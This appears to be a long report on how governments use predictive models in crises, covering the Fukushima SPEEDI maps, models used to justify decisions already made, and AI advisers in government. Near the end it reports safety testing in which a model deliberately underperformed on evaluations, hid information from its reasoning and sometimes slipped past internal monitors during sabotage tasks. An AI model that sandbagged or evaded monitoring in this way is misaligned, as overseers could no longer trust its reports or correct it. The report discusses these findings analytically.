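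SPEEDI produced maps forecasting the fallout, but they lacked an estimate of how much radioactive material the plant was releasing. The official inquiries disagreed about whether the maps were useful without it. In the popular account, the government hid an accurate forecast from the people who needed it.

### From reactor data to evacuation advice

The Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, which the Japanese cabinet set up in May 2011, described how the system should have worked. Instruments at the plant would send readings to a government computer system called ERSS, which would estimate how much radioactive material was escaping. SPEEDI would combine that estimate with the weather and the terrain to map the expected airborne concentration and radiation dose. The science ministry would send the maps to the nuclear regulator (NISA), the Nuclear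 Safety Commission, the prefecture and the Off-site Center, a local emergency headquarters. Officials would use the maps to discuss how to protect residents. They had practised this in Fukushima in 2008.

The first link failed within a minute of the earthquake on 11 March. According to *Emergency Response Measures Primarily Implemented outside the Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Power Station*, a chapter of the committee's final report, the plant's operator, TEPCO, had tried to install a relay device for the data in November 2010. The cable to its backup battery was too short, and TEPCO never finished the installation, so the relay stopped when the power went off. Even with the battery, the relay might have run for only about two hours, and the government's data line failed that afternoon.

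At 16:49 the centre that ran SPEEDI switched it to emergency mode. The centre had no estimate of the release, so it assumed that the plant was emitting one becquerel an hour, a tiny amount of radioactivity, and calculated where that would go.

### What a unit-release map can show

A map for an assumed release is useful because the calculated dose grows in proportion to the amount released. If Q<sub>1</sub> and Q<sub>2</sub> are the amounts released in two successive hours, the dose at a given place is

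dose = Q<sub>1</sub>k<sub>1</sub> + Q<sub>2</sub>k<sub>2</sub>

where k<sub>1</sub> and k<sub>2</sub> are the doses that one becquerel would cause there if it escaped in the first or second hour. SPEEDI could calculate the k values from weather and terrain, but not the Q values.

In an invented example, k<sub>1</sub> is 8 in village A and 2 in village B, so A receives four times as much as B of whatever the plant releases in the first hour. Then the wind turns, and k<sub>2</sub> is 0 in A and 8 in B. If the plant releases one unit in each hour, A receives 8 and B receives 10. If it releases one unit in the first hour and ten in the second, A still receives 8 but B receives 82. The maps would show which village was downwind in each hour, but not which hour mattered more or whether either village was in danger.

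Measurements can supply the missing amount:

actual release = assumed release × (measured dose rate / calculated dose rate)

The Nuclear Safety Commission began working backwards in this way on 17 March. Its first results used readings from only three places.

Guidelines from before the accident covered the loss of release data. According to the Atomic Energy Society of Japan's *Insights Concerning the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident Vol. 1*, the guidelines advised officials to use unit-release maps to decide where to measure radiation, and to keep comparing the forecast weather with the actual weather. The agencies had never agreed on whether such maps could also guide an evacuation.

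### From the first map to publication

| Date and time in 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 March, 16:49 | SPEEDI enters emergency mode and hourly maps begin |
| 11 March, 21:23 | The government orders people within 3 km to leave |
| 12 March, about 01:30 | NISA receives a map for reactor 1, which it passes to the prime minister's office |
| 12 March, 05:44 | The order extends to 10 km, and Namie moves its town office to its Tsushima district |
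| 12 March, 18:25 | The order extends to 20 km |
| 15 March, 02:32 | The Off-site Center receives a 24-hour forecast |
| 15 March, morning | Namie's mayor decides to move residents to the city of Nihonmatsu |
| 15 March, 11:00 | The government tells people 20 to 30 km away to stay indoors |
| 15 March, evening | A monitoring team finds very high radiation in Namie |
| 21 March, 00:31 | SPEEDI's operator emails a map that the US embassy passes on |
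| 23 March, about 21:00 | The Nuclear Safety Commission publishes its first SPEEDI result |
| 25 April to 3 May | The government announces and completes the release of the other results |

The hourly maps went to the science ministry, NISA's emergency centre and the Nuclear Safety Commission. The earthquake had broken the data links to Fukushima, so SPEEDI's operator faxed copies to the Off-site Center and, from the night of 12 March, emailed them to the prefecture. None of these organisations used the hourly maps to discuss evacuation or considered publishing them, because the maps did not show real doses.

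The agencies also ran SPEEDI with larger assumed releases, NISA 45 times by 15 March and the science ministry 38 times by 16 March. When NISA sent a result to the prime minister's office early on 12 March, it added a note that the prediction was unreliable because the release was assumed. The staff there treated the result as background information and did not report it to Prime Minister Naoto Kan.

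Namie's officials had no SPEEDI maps. Tsushima, in the northwest of the town, was more than 20 km from the plant and seemed safe. *Without SPEEDI, residents fled in direction of radiation*, an Asahi Shimbun article, mentions children playing outside and quotes a man who remembered that most people thought only about their distance from the plant. On 15 March the mayor decided to move people on to Nihonmatsu. The Investigation Committee thought that those who left from about 15:00 onward probably travelled in the same direction as the plume.

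American officials had SPEEDI maps before the Japanese public did. A member of staff at the US embassy in Tokyo forwarded a map from SPEEDI's operator by email two days before the first public release (Hinds, 2011, *21MAR 0031 Speedi Data*). The email does not show when the US military first received such maps. The Americans also measured the fallout themselves, using a US military aircraft between 17 and 20 March. They gave the results to Japanese agencies during those days and published them around 22 March.

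The evidence only partly supports the story that ministers suppressed the maps to prevent panic. The Investigation Committee's interim report said that someone at a science ministry meeting on 15 March had warned that publication could cause "unnecessary confusion". The committee withdrew this claim in its final report because other people at the meeting effectively denied it. The results discussed at the meeting assumed that all the radioactive material had escaped at once, which had not happened. By mid-April, however, the agencies had almost agreed to withhold every calculation based on such assumptions, on the grounds that publishing them would confuse people. Yukio Edano, the chief cabinet secretary, overruled them on 25 April.

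Nobody was clearly responsible for the maps either. On 16 March Edano told the Nuclear Safety Commission to evaluate radiation measurements, but did not mention SPEEDI. The science ministry decided that this made the commission responsible for running SPEEDI and publishing its results, and sent it the two operators. The commission thought it had only gained the ability to run its own calculations.

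### How well the maps matched the fallout

In September 2012 the prefecture published readings from monitoring posts within 30 km of the plant. Chino compared the maps with these readings in *Verification! Predicted Information Provided from SPEEDI during the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident*. He worked at the Japan Atomic Energy Agency and had co-written an early technical description of SPEEDI, so he was not a neutral judge, but the readings came from an independent source.

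On the afternoon of 12 March, operators vented reactor 1, releasing gas to lower its pressure, and the reactor building later exploded. At 15:00 a monitoring post northwest of the plant recorded 1,590 microsieverts an hour (the sievert is a unit of radiation dose). The hourly maps showed the plume moving northwest one or two hours later than it did, but they predicted the plume from the explosion almost exactly. On 15 and 16 March the wind turned clockwise and then back, and the maps showed these shifts up to three hours late.

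The maps failed when there was almost no wind. This happened on the mornings of 12 and 13 March, when radiation rose slightly in several directions near the plant. For most of 13 and 14 March the plume blew out to sea, where there were no monitoring posts to check the predictions against.

The hourly maps were also poorly suited to planning a long journey, because they covered only the next two hours and, at first, an area of 25 by 25 km. If the plant was at the centre, they stopped about 12 km away, well short of Tsushima. On the morning of 15 March, they could not have shown Namie's mayor where the plume would be that evening.

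Two special forecasts are much better evidence of a missed opportunity than the hourly maps. The first, which reached the Off-site Center at 02:32, predicted that radiation would rise to the south until late morning and to the northwest in the evening, which almost matched the later measurements. The second, which reached NISA's emergency centre at 06:51, predicted contaminated ground in the northwest. But the Off-site Center was in Okuma, inside the evacuation zone, and its staff were moving out that day.

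Officials did use SPEEDI to decide where to measure. According to Chino, its prediction let the science ministry quickly send a monitoring team to the contaminated area in the northwest. On the evening of 15 March, a ministry team measured 330 microsieverts an hour in Namie. If that rate held, a person outdoors would pass Japan's 10-millisievert threshold for sheltering in about 30 hours and its 50-millisievert threshold for evacuation in about six days.

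Later dose estimates confirmed the direction but not all of the amounts. On 23 March the Nuclear Safety Commission calculated that infants outside the evacuation zone, to the northwest and south, could have received more than 100 millisieverts to the thyroid if they had been outdoors 24 hours a day. When officials examined children in Iwaki, Kawamata and Iitate a few days later, none exceeded the screening level. The results were reassuring for those three places, but the examinations did not measure the doses Namie's evacuees had received on the road.

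Iwasaki (2013) notes that the contamination followed the wind and the rain, while the government had drawn its zones as circles. Rain could deposit fallout on places more than 30 km from the plant, and a map of airborne radioactivity alone would not show which ones.

### Where the inquiries disagreed

In *Wrap-up and Recommendations*, the last chapter of its final report, the Investigation Committee concluded that the unit-release maps could have helped local governments and residents choose a better time or direction to leave. In its main example, 15 March, people could have stayed indoors until about 07:00 the next day, when the predicted plume no longer crossed any evacuation route. But nobody could have known on the afternoon of the 15th that waiting would help without a longer forecast than the hourly maps.

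Some evacuees could realistically choose only when to leave. Many people from Minamisoma, the city north of Namie, took the northwestern road because one alternative passed close to the plant and they thought the earthquake and tsunami had badly damaged the other.

The Japanese parliament's commission, NAIIC, criticised the authorities, and its chairman called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster". But it was more sceptical of SPEEDI than the Investigation Committee was. According to Chino, it concluded that the predictions were of limited use for deciding on evacuation and that Japan should strengthen its emergency monitoring instead. He lists a private inquiry and the Japanese government's own report to the International Atomic Energy Agency as sharing the Investigation Committee's view.

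The two conclusions are partly compatible. The Investigation Committee wrote in its interim report that SPEEDI could not have set the evacuation zones, because it could not predict the dose, but the committee thought the maps would have helped with the direction of evacuation. A town needs to know the dose to decide whether to leave, but Namie had already decided to leave, and a map that was roughly right about the wind was better than no map. The Investigation Committee therefore has the stronger case on the direction of evacuation, at least for 15 March.

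The science ministry later admitted failings, as the Asahi Shimbun reported in *Science ministry admits failings in handling of SPEEDI data*. The Japan Times editorial *SPEEDI report deepens suspicions* (2012) criticised the ministry for also arguing that nobody could have known how accurate the predictions were without data from the reactors. The argument has some merit, because Chino made his comparison afterwards, but officials could have checked the predicted wind against the observed wind at the time, as the guidelines advised.

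Officials therefore under-relied on SPEEDI, but only in choosing the route and timing of the evacuation. They were right not to draw zones from a map based on a hypothetical release. The map could not show the dose, but they were wrong to treat it as useless for the plume's direction too. Namie's mayor did not under-rely on SPEEDI, because nobody had given him its results, so the failure in his case was one of communication.

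Even if the maps had been communicated better, the government might not have acted quickly. It had the measurement of 330 microsieverts an hour on 15 March and more high readings over the next few days. On 20 March the Nuclear Safety Commission still saw no immediate need to change the zones, because it expected radiation to fall. At the end of the month it estimated that people in the worst-affected places had already received about 21 millisieverts, even allowing for the protection of wooden houses. Officials then advised residents there to stay indoors as much as possible. The government did not add the rest of Namie and the village of Iitate to the areas to be evacuated until 22 April, and it gave residents about a month to leave.

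### The regulator's decision in 2014

Japan's new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, changed the rules for evacuation in February 2013. According to Kawada, in *SPEEDI radiation forecasting dropped by NRA as primary alert system*, people within 5 km of a plant would leave immediately in a severe accident. Those up to 30 km away would stay indoors at first, and officials would use nearby radiation measurements to decide whether to evacuate them. The new guidelines described SPEEDI's output as "reference information".

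This left local governments, which have to write the evacuation plans, unsure what to do with the maps. Some kept SPEEDI in their plans because they assumed it was still reliable, and municipalities across the country asked the regulator how to use it.

The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *緊急時迅速放射能影響予測ネットワークシステム(SPEEDI)の運用について* (2014), a decision of 8 October on how to operate SPEEDI, ruled out using the system's calculations to decide on evacuation. The regulator reasoned that nobody can know in advance when a plant will release radioactive material or how much, and that weather forecasts are always uncertain. It concluded that acting on the predictions could increase people's exposure. SPEEDI might still be useful for other purposes once a release had ended and the fallout had settled. The regulator also planned to stop staffing the system around the clock from April 2015.

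Whether following a map raises or lowers exposure depends on how often the map is wrong and what people would otherwise do. Suppose a plume is coming, and residents would receive 4 millisieverts indoors or 10 if it caught them on the road. A map shows a clear road. If the map is wrong with probability p, leaving gives them an average dose of 10p millisieverts, which is lower than the dose indoors only if p is below 0.4. The regulator's rule compares following the map with staying indoors, and following a bad map can easily be worse. But if people are going to leave anyway, as in Namie, the alternative to following the map is choosing a road without it, so any map that is right more often than chance helps.

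Measurements record actual radiation, but they detect a plume only after it has arrived, and they need instruments that survive the disaster. In 2011 the earthquake and tsunami disrupted monitoring so badly that systematic measurements began only on 15 March, the day of the worst fallout in the northwest. The regulator said it was strengthening its monitoring network, which its rule clearly required. It had good reason not to use SPEEDI to decide whether people should leave, but a weaker case for excluding the maps when officials choose routes for people who are already leaving.

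## Models as justification for decisions already favoured

Officials planning the Fukushima evacuation did not use SPEEDI's maps. A model can have just as little influence when officials quote it in every speech, because they may have already decided and be using the model only for legitimation, as an argument that others will accept.

The political scientist Christina Boswell infers that such uses are common from how much research governments pay for and then ignore. In *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge*, she notes that the British civil service was spending about £1.4 billion a year on policy research in the early 2000s. Yet governments often disregard research findings, including those of their own research units. The usual explanations are electoral pressure, officials with no time to read, and researchers who write about the wrong things. These may explain why governments ignore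 research, but not why they keep paying for it. Boswell concludes that research must be valuable for something besides improving policy.

Her earlier article *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge* (2008) distinguishes three uses of expertise and suggests how an outsider might recognise them.

| Use | Aim | Typical signs |
|---|---|---|
| Solving a problem | Better results | Decision-makers follow the research closely and do not much care who knows it |
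| Gaining authority | A reputation for competence | The organisation advertises its research widely, but decision-makers have little contact with the researchers |
| Supporting a position | Winning a dispute over policy | Senior officials choose the topics and publicise helpful findings, with little interest in the methods |

Boswell uses "legitimizing" to mean gaining authority, whereas using a model to justify a decision already favoured corresponds to supporting a position. She expects this mostly where both sides of a dispute accept technical evidence as a way of settling it. She also says that symbolic uses of research need not be calculated, since officials may commission a study simply because that is what a proper organisation does. An official can therefore use a model for legitimation and still sincerely believe in it.

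### Why agencies bind themselves to calculations

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that a government's fondness for numbers tends to reflect distrust of its experts rather than their power. An agency under attack from outsiders has to show that its decision followed from a rule anyone could have applied, whereas an agency whose judgement everyone trusts can simply decide. In a later essay, *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996), Porter compares such rules to a tax code, which is long and rigid because nobody trusts taxpayers to work out their own fair share.

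His main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways. Early in the twentieth century, according to *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, others usually accepted the Corps's numbers on its authority alone. The congressmen who oversaw it wanted projects for their own districts and seldom examined the numbers closely. The Flood Control Act of 1936 then allowed flood-control projects only if the Corps found that their benefits exceeded their costs. The act also paid for far more construction, which brought stronger opponents.

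Electricity companies disliked competition from public dams and said the Corps had overestimated the value of the dams' power. Railways objected to subsidised canals and made the Corps explain how it forecast freight and which interest rates it assumed. The choice of rate could decide the result. For example, if a dam costs $20 million and prevents $1 million of damage a year for 50 years, those benefits are worth $25.7 million today at 3 per cent interest, and the ratio of benefits to costs is 1.29. At 6 per cent they are worth $15.8 million and the ratio is 0.79, so the dam fails the test that benefits must exceed costs.

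The companies rarely won, but their questions made it hard for the Corps to rely on its own discretion. A dispute with the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams, did more damage. Both agencies wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the choice between them was to depend on whether the dam would do more for irrigation or for flood control. The agencies measured benefits differently and reached contradictory answers. *In Numbers We Trust*, Jerome Ravetz's review of Porter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, adds that large and small farmers manipulated the rival analyses for their own ends. Congress backed the Corps, President Franklin Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the fight lasted more than a decade. Officials then worked towards uniform rules and recruited economists to apply them.

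On the Kings River, both agencies used numbers to support positions they already held. But Porter's theory explains why an agency wants a calculation, not whether a particular calculation was a pretext, because the Corps could have calculated honestly even while under attack.

### Cherwell's minute on German housing

On 30 March 1942 Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, sent the prime minister a short minute on what bombing could do to German cities. (Some accounts use Cherwell's earlier name, Frederick Lindemann.) Researchers were studying German raids on Birmingham and Hull, and Cherwell took from their work that one ton of bombs on a built-up area made 100 to 200 people homeless. He expected a bomber to fly about 14 missions in its lifetime and to carry 3 tons on each, or about 40 tons in total. The factories were due to produce about 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943.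 If half of their bombs hit built-up areas, then

10,000 × 40 × ½ = 200,000 tons

200,000 × (100 to 200) = 20 to 40 million people made homeless

About 22 million Germans lived in the 58 towns with more than 100,000 inhabitants. Cherwell concluded that bombing could drive most of them, about a third of all Germans, from their homes. Hull had shown signs of strain after losing only a tenth of its houses. He wrote that ten times as much harm would surely break the German people's spirit.

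The multiplication is correct only if every bomb falls on houses that are still standing. If the bombs fell at random, some would hit ruins, and the share of people made homeless would be 1 − e<sup>−x</sup>, where x is Cherwell's total divided by 22 million. That gives 60 to 84 per cent, still a majority, and his other assumptions were more open to challenge.

Henry Tizard, another leading government scientist, wanted a smaller bombing campaign. He expected only 7,000 bombers and doubted that more than a quarter of the bombs would land on target. The table applies his two corrections to Cherwell's calculation and leaves everything else unchanged.

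| | Cherwell | With Tizard's corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers by mid-1943 | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Share of bombs on target | ½ | ¼ |
| Tons on built-up areas | 200,000 | 70,000 |
| People made homeless | 20–40 million | 7–14 million |

Tizard also objected to the timing, because new navigation aids would not be ready before 1943. In *Minute, Henry Tizard to Lord Cherwell* (1942), he doubted that the policy could be decisive before the middle of 1943. Cherwell had counted all the bombs each bomber would drop over its lifetime, even for bombers that would only just have left the factory by then.

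Patrick Blackett, by then the navy's director of operational research, thought the estimate six times too high. The novelist and scientist C. P. Snow later wrote that Tizard had found it five times too high. Tizard's two corrections reduce it by a factor of only about three, so if Snow was right, Tizard must have allowed for something more, perhaps the delay. Snow's account isn't entirely reliable, however. Wilkie, in *Massacre by miscalculation*, quotes him as saying that Cherwell's minute promised to destroy half the houses in every town of 50,000 people or more. The minute covered towns of over 100,000, and the "half" in it was the share of bombs that would hit built-up areas.

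Popular accounts, such as Spartacus Educational's *Henry Tizard*, add that the post-war bombing survey found the estimate ten times too high. In *Letter, SZ to Earl of Birkenhead* (1961), Solly Zuckerman, a scientist who had studied the raids on Hull and Birmingham, traced this claim to a lecture by Blackett. He reported that the US Strategic Bombing Survey's volume on housing contained nothing about an overestimate by Cherwell. The survey estimated that bombing had made about 7.5 million Germans homeless by the end of the war. That is about a third of Cherwell's 22 million, although the Allies had by then dropped far more than 200,000 tons of bombs on German cities.

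The more serious error concerned morale. Even if Cherwell had counted the homeless correctly, he had no good evidence that they would stop supporting the war. Zuckerman and his colleague John Bernal finished their report on Hull and Birmingham on 8 April 1942, nine days after Cherwell sent his minute. They had found anxiety in both towns, but no mass antisocial behaviour and no measurable effect on health. The American survey later found much the same in Germany, where bombing lowered people's morale but they kept working efficiently as long as they had the means.

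### Telling legitimation from over-reliance

A minister who believes a bad calculation may justify a decision in the same words as one who merely finds the calculation convenient. To tell them apart, historians can ask whether the decision or the model came first, whether officials suppressed contrary output, and whether the opposite result would have changed the decision.

Much of the decision was made before Cherwell wrote his minute. On 14 February 1942, more than six weeks earlier, the Air Ministry had ordered Bomber Command to attack the centres of German cities. In September 1941 the Air Staff had used damage to British towns to calculate that 4,000 bombers could destroy 43 German ones. Baker (1942), in *Minute, J.W. Baker to Norman Bottomley*, found only slight differences between Cherwell's tonnage and an estimate the Air Staff already had from the RAF commander Arthur Tedder.

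The government had not settled how many aircraft and factories Bomber Command should have, and the army and navy wanted a larger share. Archibald Sinclair, the minister for the air force, welcomed Cherwell's help in this dispute. In *Minute, Sir Archibald Sinclair to Winston Churchill* (1942), he called the calculation "simple, clear and convincing", though he warned that factories could build enough bombers only if certain conditions were met.

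Tizard and Blackett put their objections to senior officials, and the Cabinet asked a judge, John Singleton, to examine the dispute. He reported in May that Germany probably could not withstand 12 to 18 months of intensified bombing if Russia held out on land. Cherwell did not change his advice. In *Letter, Lord Cherwell to Henry Tizard* (1942), he replied that even a campaign based on Tizard's low figures would be catastrophic for Germany. Since his conclusion held even with an estimate two thirds lower, it did not depend much on the estimate.

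The government might still have acted differently if Cherwell had reported that bombing would fail. In August 1941 an analysis he had requested of photographs showed that only about a third of the crews who claimed to have attacked their targets had come within five miles of them. By November the RAF was conserving its bombers, partly because of these poor results. After a second discouraging report, Bomber Command might have lost some of its new aircraft. Cherwell's minute therefore served to legitimise the Air Ministry's existing choice of targets, but it may have influenced the size of the force. Ministers who gave it weight in deciding that size relied too much on it, since Tizard's objections and the survey of Hull and Birmingham were both available in April.

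In its 1967 publicity campaign, the Johnson administration favoured figures that supported its case over those that didn't. Public support for the Vietnam War was falling, and the White House wanted to persuade Americans that the war was going well. In November, General Westmoreland and Ellsworth Bunker, the US ambassador in Saigon, came home to give speeches and interviews. Officials told the press that about two thirds of South Vietnam's people lived in secure areas, a figure based on hamlet grades that district advisers still chose by their own impressions. Johnson was already committed to the war, though McNamara privately doubted it.

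CIA analysts, meanwhile, thought the military's estimate of enemy strength was much too low, partly because it left out most of the part-time militia in the villages. In August, Westmoreland's deputy, General Creighton Abrams, warned Washington in a cable that adding these people, about 120,000, would lead reporters to a gloomy conclusion. The official intelligence estimate in November left them out of its total. The military had a reasonable argument for this, since many of the militia were poorly armed and rarely left their villages. But Abrams's cable was about press coverage, which should not affect who counts as a soldier, and this is strong evidence of legitimation.

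The British phrase "following the science" is a harder case. Ministers used it often in the spring of 2020, but they could not learn from Imperial's Report 9 how many months of schooling were worth giving up to reduce demand for hospital beds. They had to judge that themselves. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, later told the Covid inquiry that he and Patrick Vallance had at first welcomed the phrase but that it had become a millstone round their necks.

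There is little sign that Boris Johnson wanted the first lockdown before he saw the evidence, so it was not legitimation in the usual sense. He would probably have been glad to avoid it if the models and hospital data had shown that the health service could cope. In the autumn, he resisted SAGE's advice to lock down for almost six weeks. He was entitled to weigh other considerations, but he could not then claim simply to be following the scientists. Ministers used that slogan more to make the government look competent than to defend a particular policy, so in Boswell's terms it was mainly a way of gaining authority.

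### Numbers that outsiders can use

Published numbers also limit the officials who publish them. The Corps of Engineers builds dams, but its own benefit-cost ratios repeatedly stopped it from building them in the Chehalis basin in Washington state. According to an article from the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, the Corps calculated in 1944 that the costs of its proposed dams were 153 per cent of the benefits, a ratio of about 0.65. After local governments asked it to look again in 1966, the Corps found no new site with a ratio above 0.4, and it built no dams.

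Local supporters then paid for their own analysis. In 2009 a study for the Chehalis Basin Flood Authority put the ratio at 2.02. It credited the dams with saving $300 million by making it unnecessary to raise a motorway, although it was unclear whether anyone would otherwise have raised it. Without this credit the dams would have failed the test. The consultants on the next study would receive the rest of a $480,000 budget only if the first $250,000 of work revealed no "fatal flaws", and it revealed none.

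The Flood Authority case supports both sides. The Authority got the answer it wanted, but critics could find the $300 million because the consultants had written it down. Tizard could likewise dispute Cherwell's numbers because the minute stated that there would be 10,000 bombers and that half their bombs would land on built-up areas. If Cherwell had just told Churchill that bombing would break Germany, Tizard would have had much less to correct. But Tizard was an insider with access to secret papers. Nobody outside the government could have checked the calculation, so writing it down protected the public much less than publishing it would have.

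### Why a better model is not the remedy

If a leader relies on a model too much, a more accurate model with realistic uncertainty ranges should improve the decision, because the leader will respond to its results. But when a leader uses a model to justify a decision already favoured, the results do not determine the decision. Correcting the number of bombers would not have changed Cherwell's advice, and Americans would not have learned about the missing militia from better hamlet grades. Better models might even make the problem worse, since officials can choose the most convenient of several credible results and defend it more easily.

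The remedy therefore has to change how officials commission and use models. If they must say beforehand which result would change their minds, and publish every analysis they pay for, they will find it harder to keep only the convenient ones. A determined official could still set a threshold that no plausible result would reach, but outsiders could see it and object.

Relying less on a single number may also help. The National Research Council's *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004) recommended that the Corps treat benefit-cost analysis as a main source of information about a project rather than the only test of it. The Council expected this to relieve the pressure on analysts to produce figures that were more precise than accurate. If a dam with a ratio of 0.98 can still be approved, nobody has much reason to search for the extra benefits that would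 raise it above 1. But the change would also return some discretion to the officials and politicians whom the 1936 act had restrained. Porter, whom the Council quotes, described that act as an attempt by Congress "to control its own bad habits".

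## How general-purpose AI advisers differ from earlier crisis models

An official who wants support for a policy can now ask a language model instead of commissioning a study. Language models are programs trained on huge amounts of text, and they answer almost any request in plain language within seconds. A general-purpose language model acts as an AI adviser when someone asks it to assess a situation or recommend a course of action, whether or not it uses tools such as web search.

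### What governments use now

Most official use involves documents. In late 2025, the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) opened a portal called GenAI.mil, where staff could use Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported the addition of Grok and ChatGPT on 31 August 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*, the department intends its version of ChatGPT for work such as planning, policy and logistics. In September, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported the portal's weekly use, but that figure does not show how much users relied on the answers.

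In Britain, civil servants used an AI tool called Consult to sort more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. According to government figures cited in Stokel-Walker's *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (2026), the processing took about two hours and cost £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. The CIA's deputy director said in April 2026 that AI had produced an intelligence report with no human involvement, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). The agency also plans to give its analysts AI assistants that draft assessments and check findings. A leader who never uses a chatbot may therefore still read what one produces, and an AI summary can omit a caveat as easily as the border ministry's slide did.

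Armed forces also use AI to choose targets. The main American system is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built to combine satellite images, intelligence reports and other data. A Pentagon official said the number of Maven users doubled to over 100,000 between January and September 2026, after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Maven's older programs look for objects in images. Only the language model, which lets people question the system in ordinary words, is an AI adviser. At the start of the war, that model was Anthropic's Claude.

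Accounts of Claude's role differ. *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (News, 2026) reports that unnamed sources told the Washington Post that Maven and Claude had generated hundreds of possible targets, with coordinates, and ranked them by importance. *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026) reports an interview in which a US Central Command spokesman said AI did the initial screening of data, leaving verification to human analysts. He declined to name the tools. A newer project, Agent Network, uses AI agents to turn intelligence into options for commanders within seconds. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* states that Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously.

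The evidence about advice to senior leaders is thinner. The clearest case is the United Arab Emirates, which introduced a "Cabinet AI Advisor" of 32 AI assistants on 2 September 2026. They analyse policies and laws, assess likely effects and make recommendations to ministers, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE launches 32 AI Cabinet advisers to support government decision-making* (2026). Elsewhere, leaders seem to use ordinary chatbots by personal choice. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he asked ChatGPT for a "second opinion". President Donald Trump told reporters in September 2026 that he used AI but would not say how. Two British technology ministers do not use chatbots for ministerial business, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026), although a predecessor had asked ChatGPT for policy advice.

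No public record shows that an AI adviser changed a head of government's decision in a war or other emergency. However, the American military openly credits the AI targeting system Maven with speeding up its strikes on Iran.

### Open questions and argued answers

Each earlier model produced one kind of result from a fixed list of inputs. SPEEDI calculated where a plume would drift, and VRYAN's power index combined elements using weights its designers had already set. Air Force planners in Vietnam could not ask the hamlet computer whether bombing a village would weaken the guerrillas there. They could have asked an AI adviser, which might have advised them to look for evidence before assuming that it would.

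A fixed list has an advantage, though, because it shows users what the model leaves out. Anyone who read Report 9 could see that Imperial's researchers had not counted the economic cost of a lockdown. An AI adviser's answer comes with no such list. The adviser's makers also cannot test every question in advance, so a good record on one kind of question is weak evidence about another. A model may summarise treaties accurately but be unreliable at predicting whether an army is about to attack, and its prose will be equally fluent on both.

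A written argument is easier to examine than a score. A Politburo member who saw the number 45 had no reasoning to dispute, whereas a staff officer can check a written assessment claim by claim and read its caveats alongside its conclusions. But good writing can also make a strong case for a wrong answer, and language models have proved highly persuasive in experiments. Prose is also vague about uncertainty, so one minister may take "likely" to mean 55 per cent and another 90 per cent.

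The wording of a question can change an AI adviser's answer. In 2026 South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, published a response from Gemini to support his view that the heads of investigative agencies could attend Cabinet meetings. Na Kyung-won, an opposition politician, then asked Gemini herself and received an answer saying that Lee's justification could threaten the agencies' political neutrality. She accused him of framing his question to get the answer he wanted, according to The Korea Times' *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (2026). Lee's office replied that he was only verifying legal facts. Both answers could be right, since a practice can be lawful and still endanger neutrality. One dispute cannot establish how sensitive Gemini is to wording, but it shows that two politicians can each find support in the same model.

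Chatbots can also give different answers to identical questions. Random variation is not a fault in itself, and CovidSim's developers dealt with theirs by averaging several runs. It becomes a problem when people stop at the answer they like. Suppose that an AI adviser supports a minister's plan in 30 per cent of its answers, and that the minister asks five times in slightly different words. If the answers are independent, the chance of at least one favourable answer is

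1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.83

A minister can keep rewording a question to an AI adviser until it produces a well-argued case for his plan, then show that answer to the Cabinet. This takes very little effort, whereas Cherwell had to find data on damaged British towns to support his view of bombing. A single quoted answer therefore deserves little trust unless the audience knows how many times the minister asked, and in what words.

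### What written reasoning reveals

Henry Tizard could halve the share of bombs that Cherwell expected to land on target and then recalculate. Nobody can do this with a language model, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers learned in training, few of which correspond to a quantity a person could name, such as the size of a bomber force.

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. The same hidden calculation produces both the steps and the answer, and the steps may omit some of what influenced the result, so they do not replace the missing equation. If the minister in the border example remarks that he favours a call-up, the model may recommend one because of the remark, while the written steps cover only the lorries.

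OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the model GPT-6 Astra, gives evidence that a model's written reasoning can be a poor guide to what it is doing. Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it deliberately underperformed in evaluations without being caught. It could also sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out certain sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was hiding messages in unrelated text.

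These results come mainly from tests in which people instructed the model to hide something, and OpenAI reports that Astra violates safety restrictions less often than Sol. The tests are therefore little guide to how often Astra misstates its reasons when an official asks an ordinary policy question. They do show that a model's reasoning can look harmless when the underlying calculation is not. The problem could also arise in other models. Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that lets a model repeat internal calculations without writing anything down. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that Astra itself alarmed them less than the prospect of other companies taking the technique further, until people could not read a model's reasoning at all.

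A model's written reasoning is still useful as an argument. If it includes the claim that the neighbour's army has stopped granting leave, the staff can check whether this is true. But they cannot conclude that the model's advice depended on that fact. To test this, they would have to remove the fact from the prompt, ask again several times, and see whether the recommendation changed.

### Advice without a track record

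Coastal Command's scientists could compare their advice with later attacks, and the COVID-19 Forecast Hub could score millions of predictions. Strategic advice can't be checked this way because grave crises are rare, no two are alike, and nobody learns what would have followed from the option the leader rejected.

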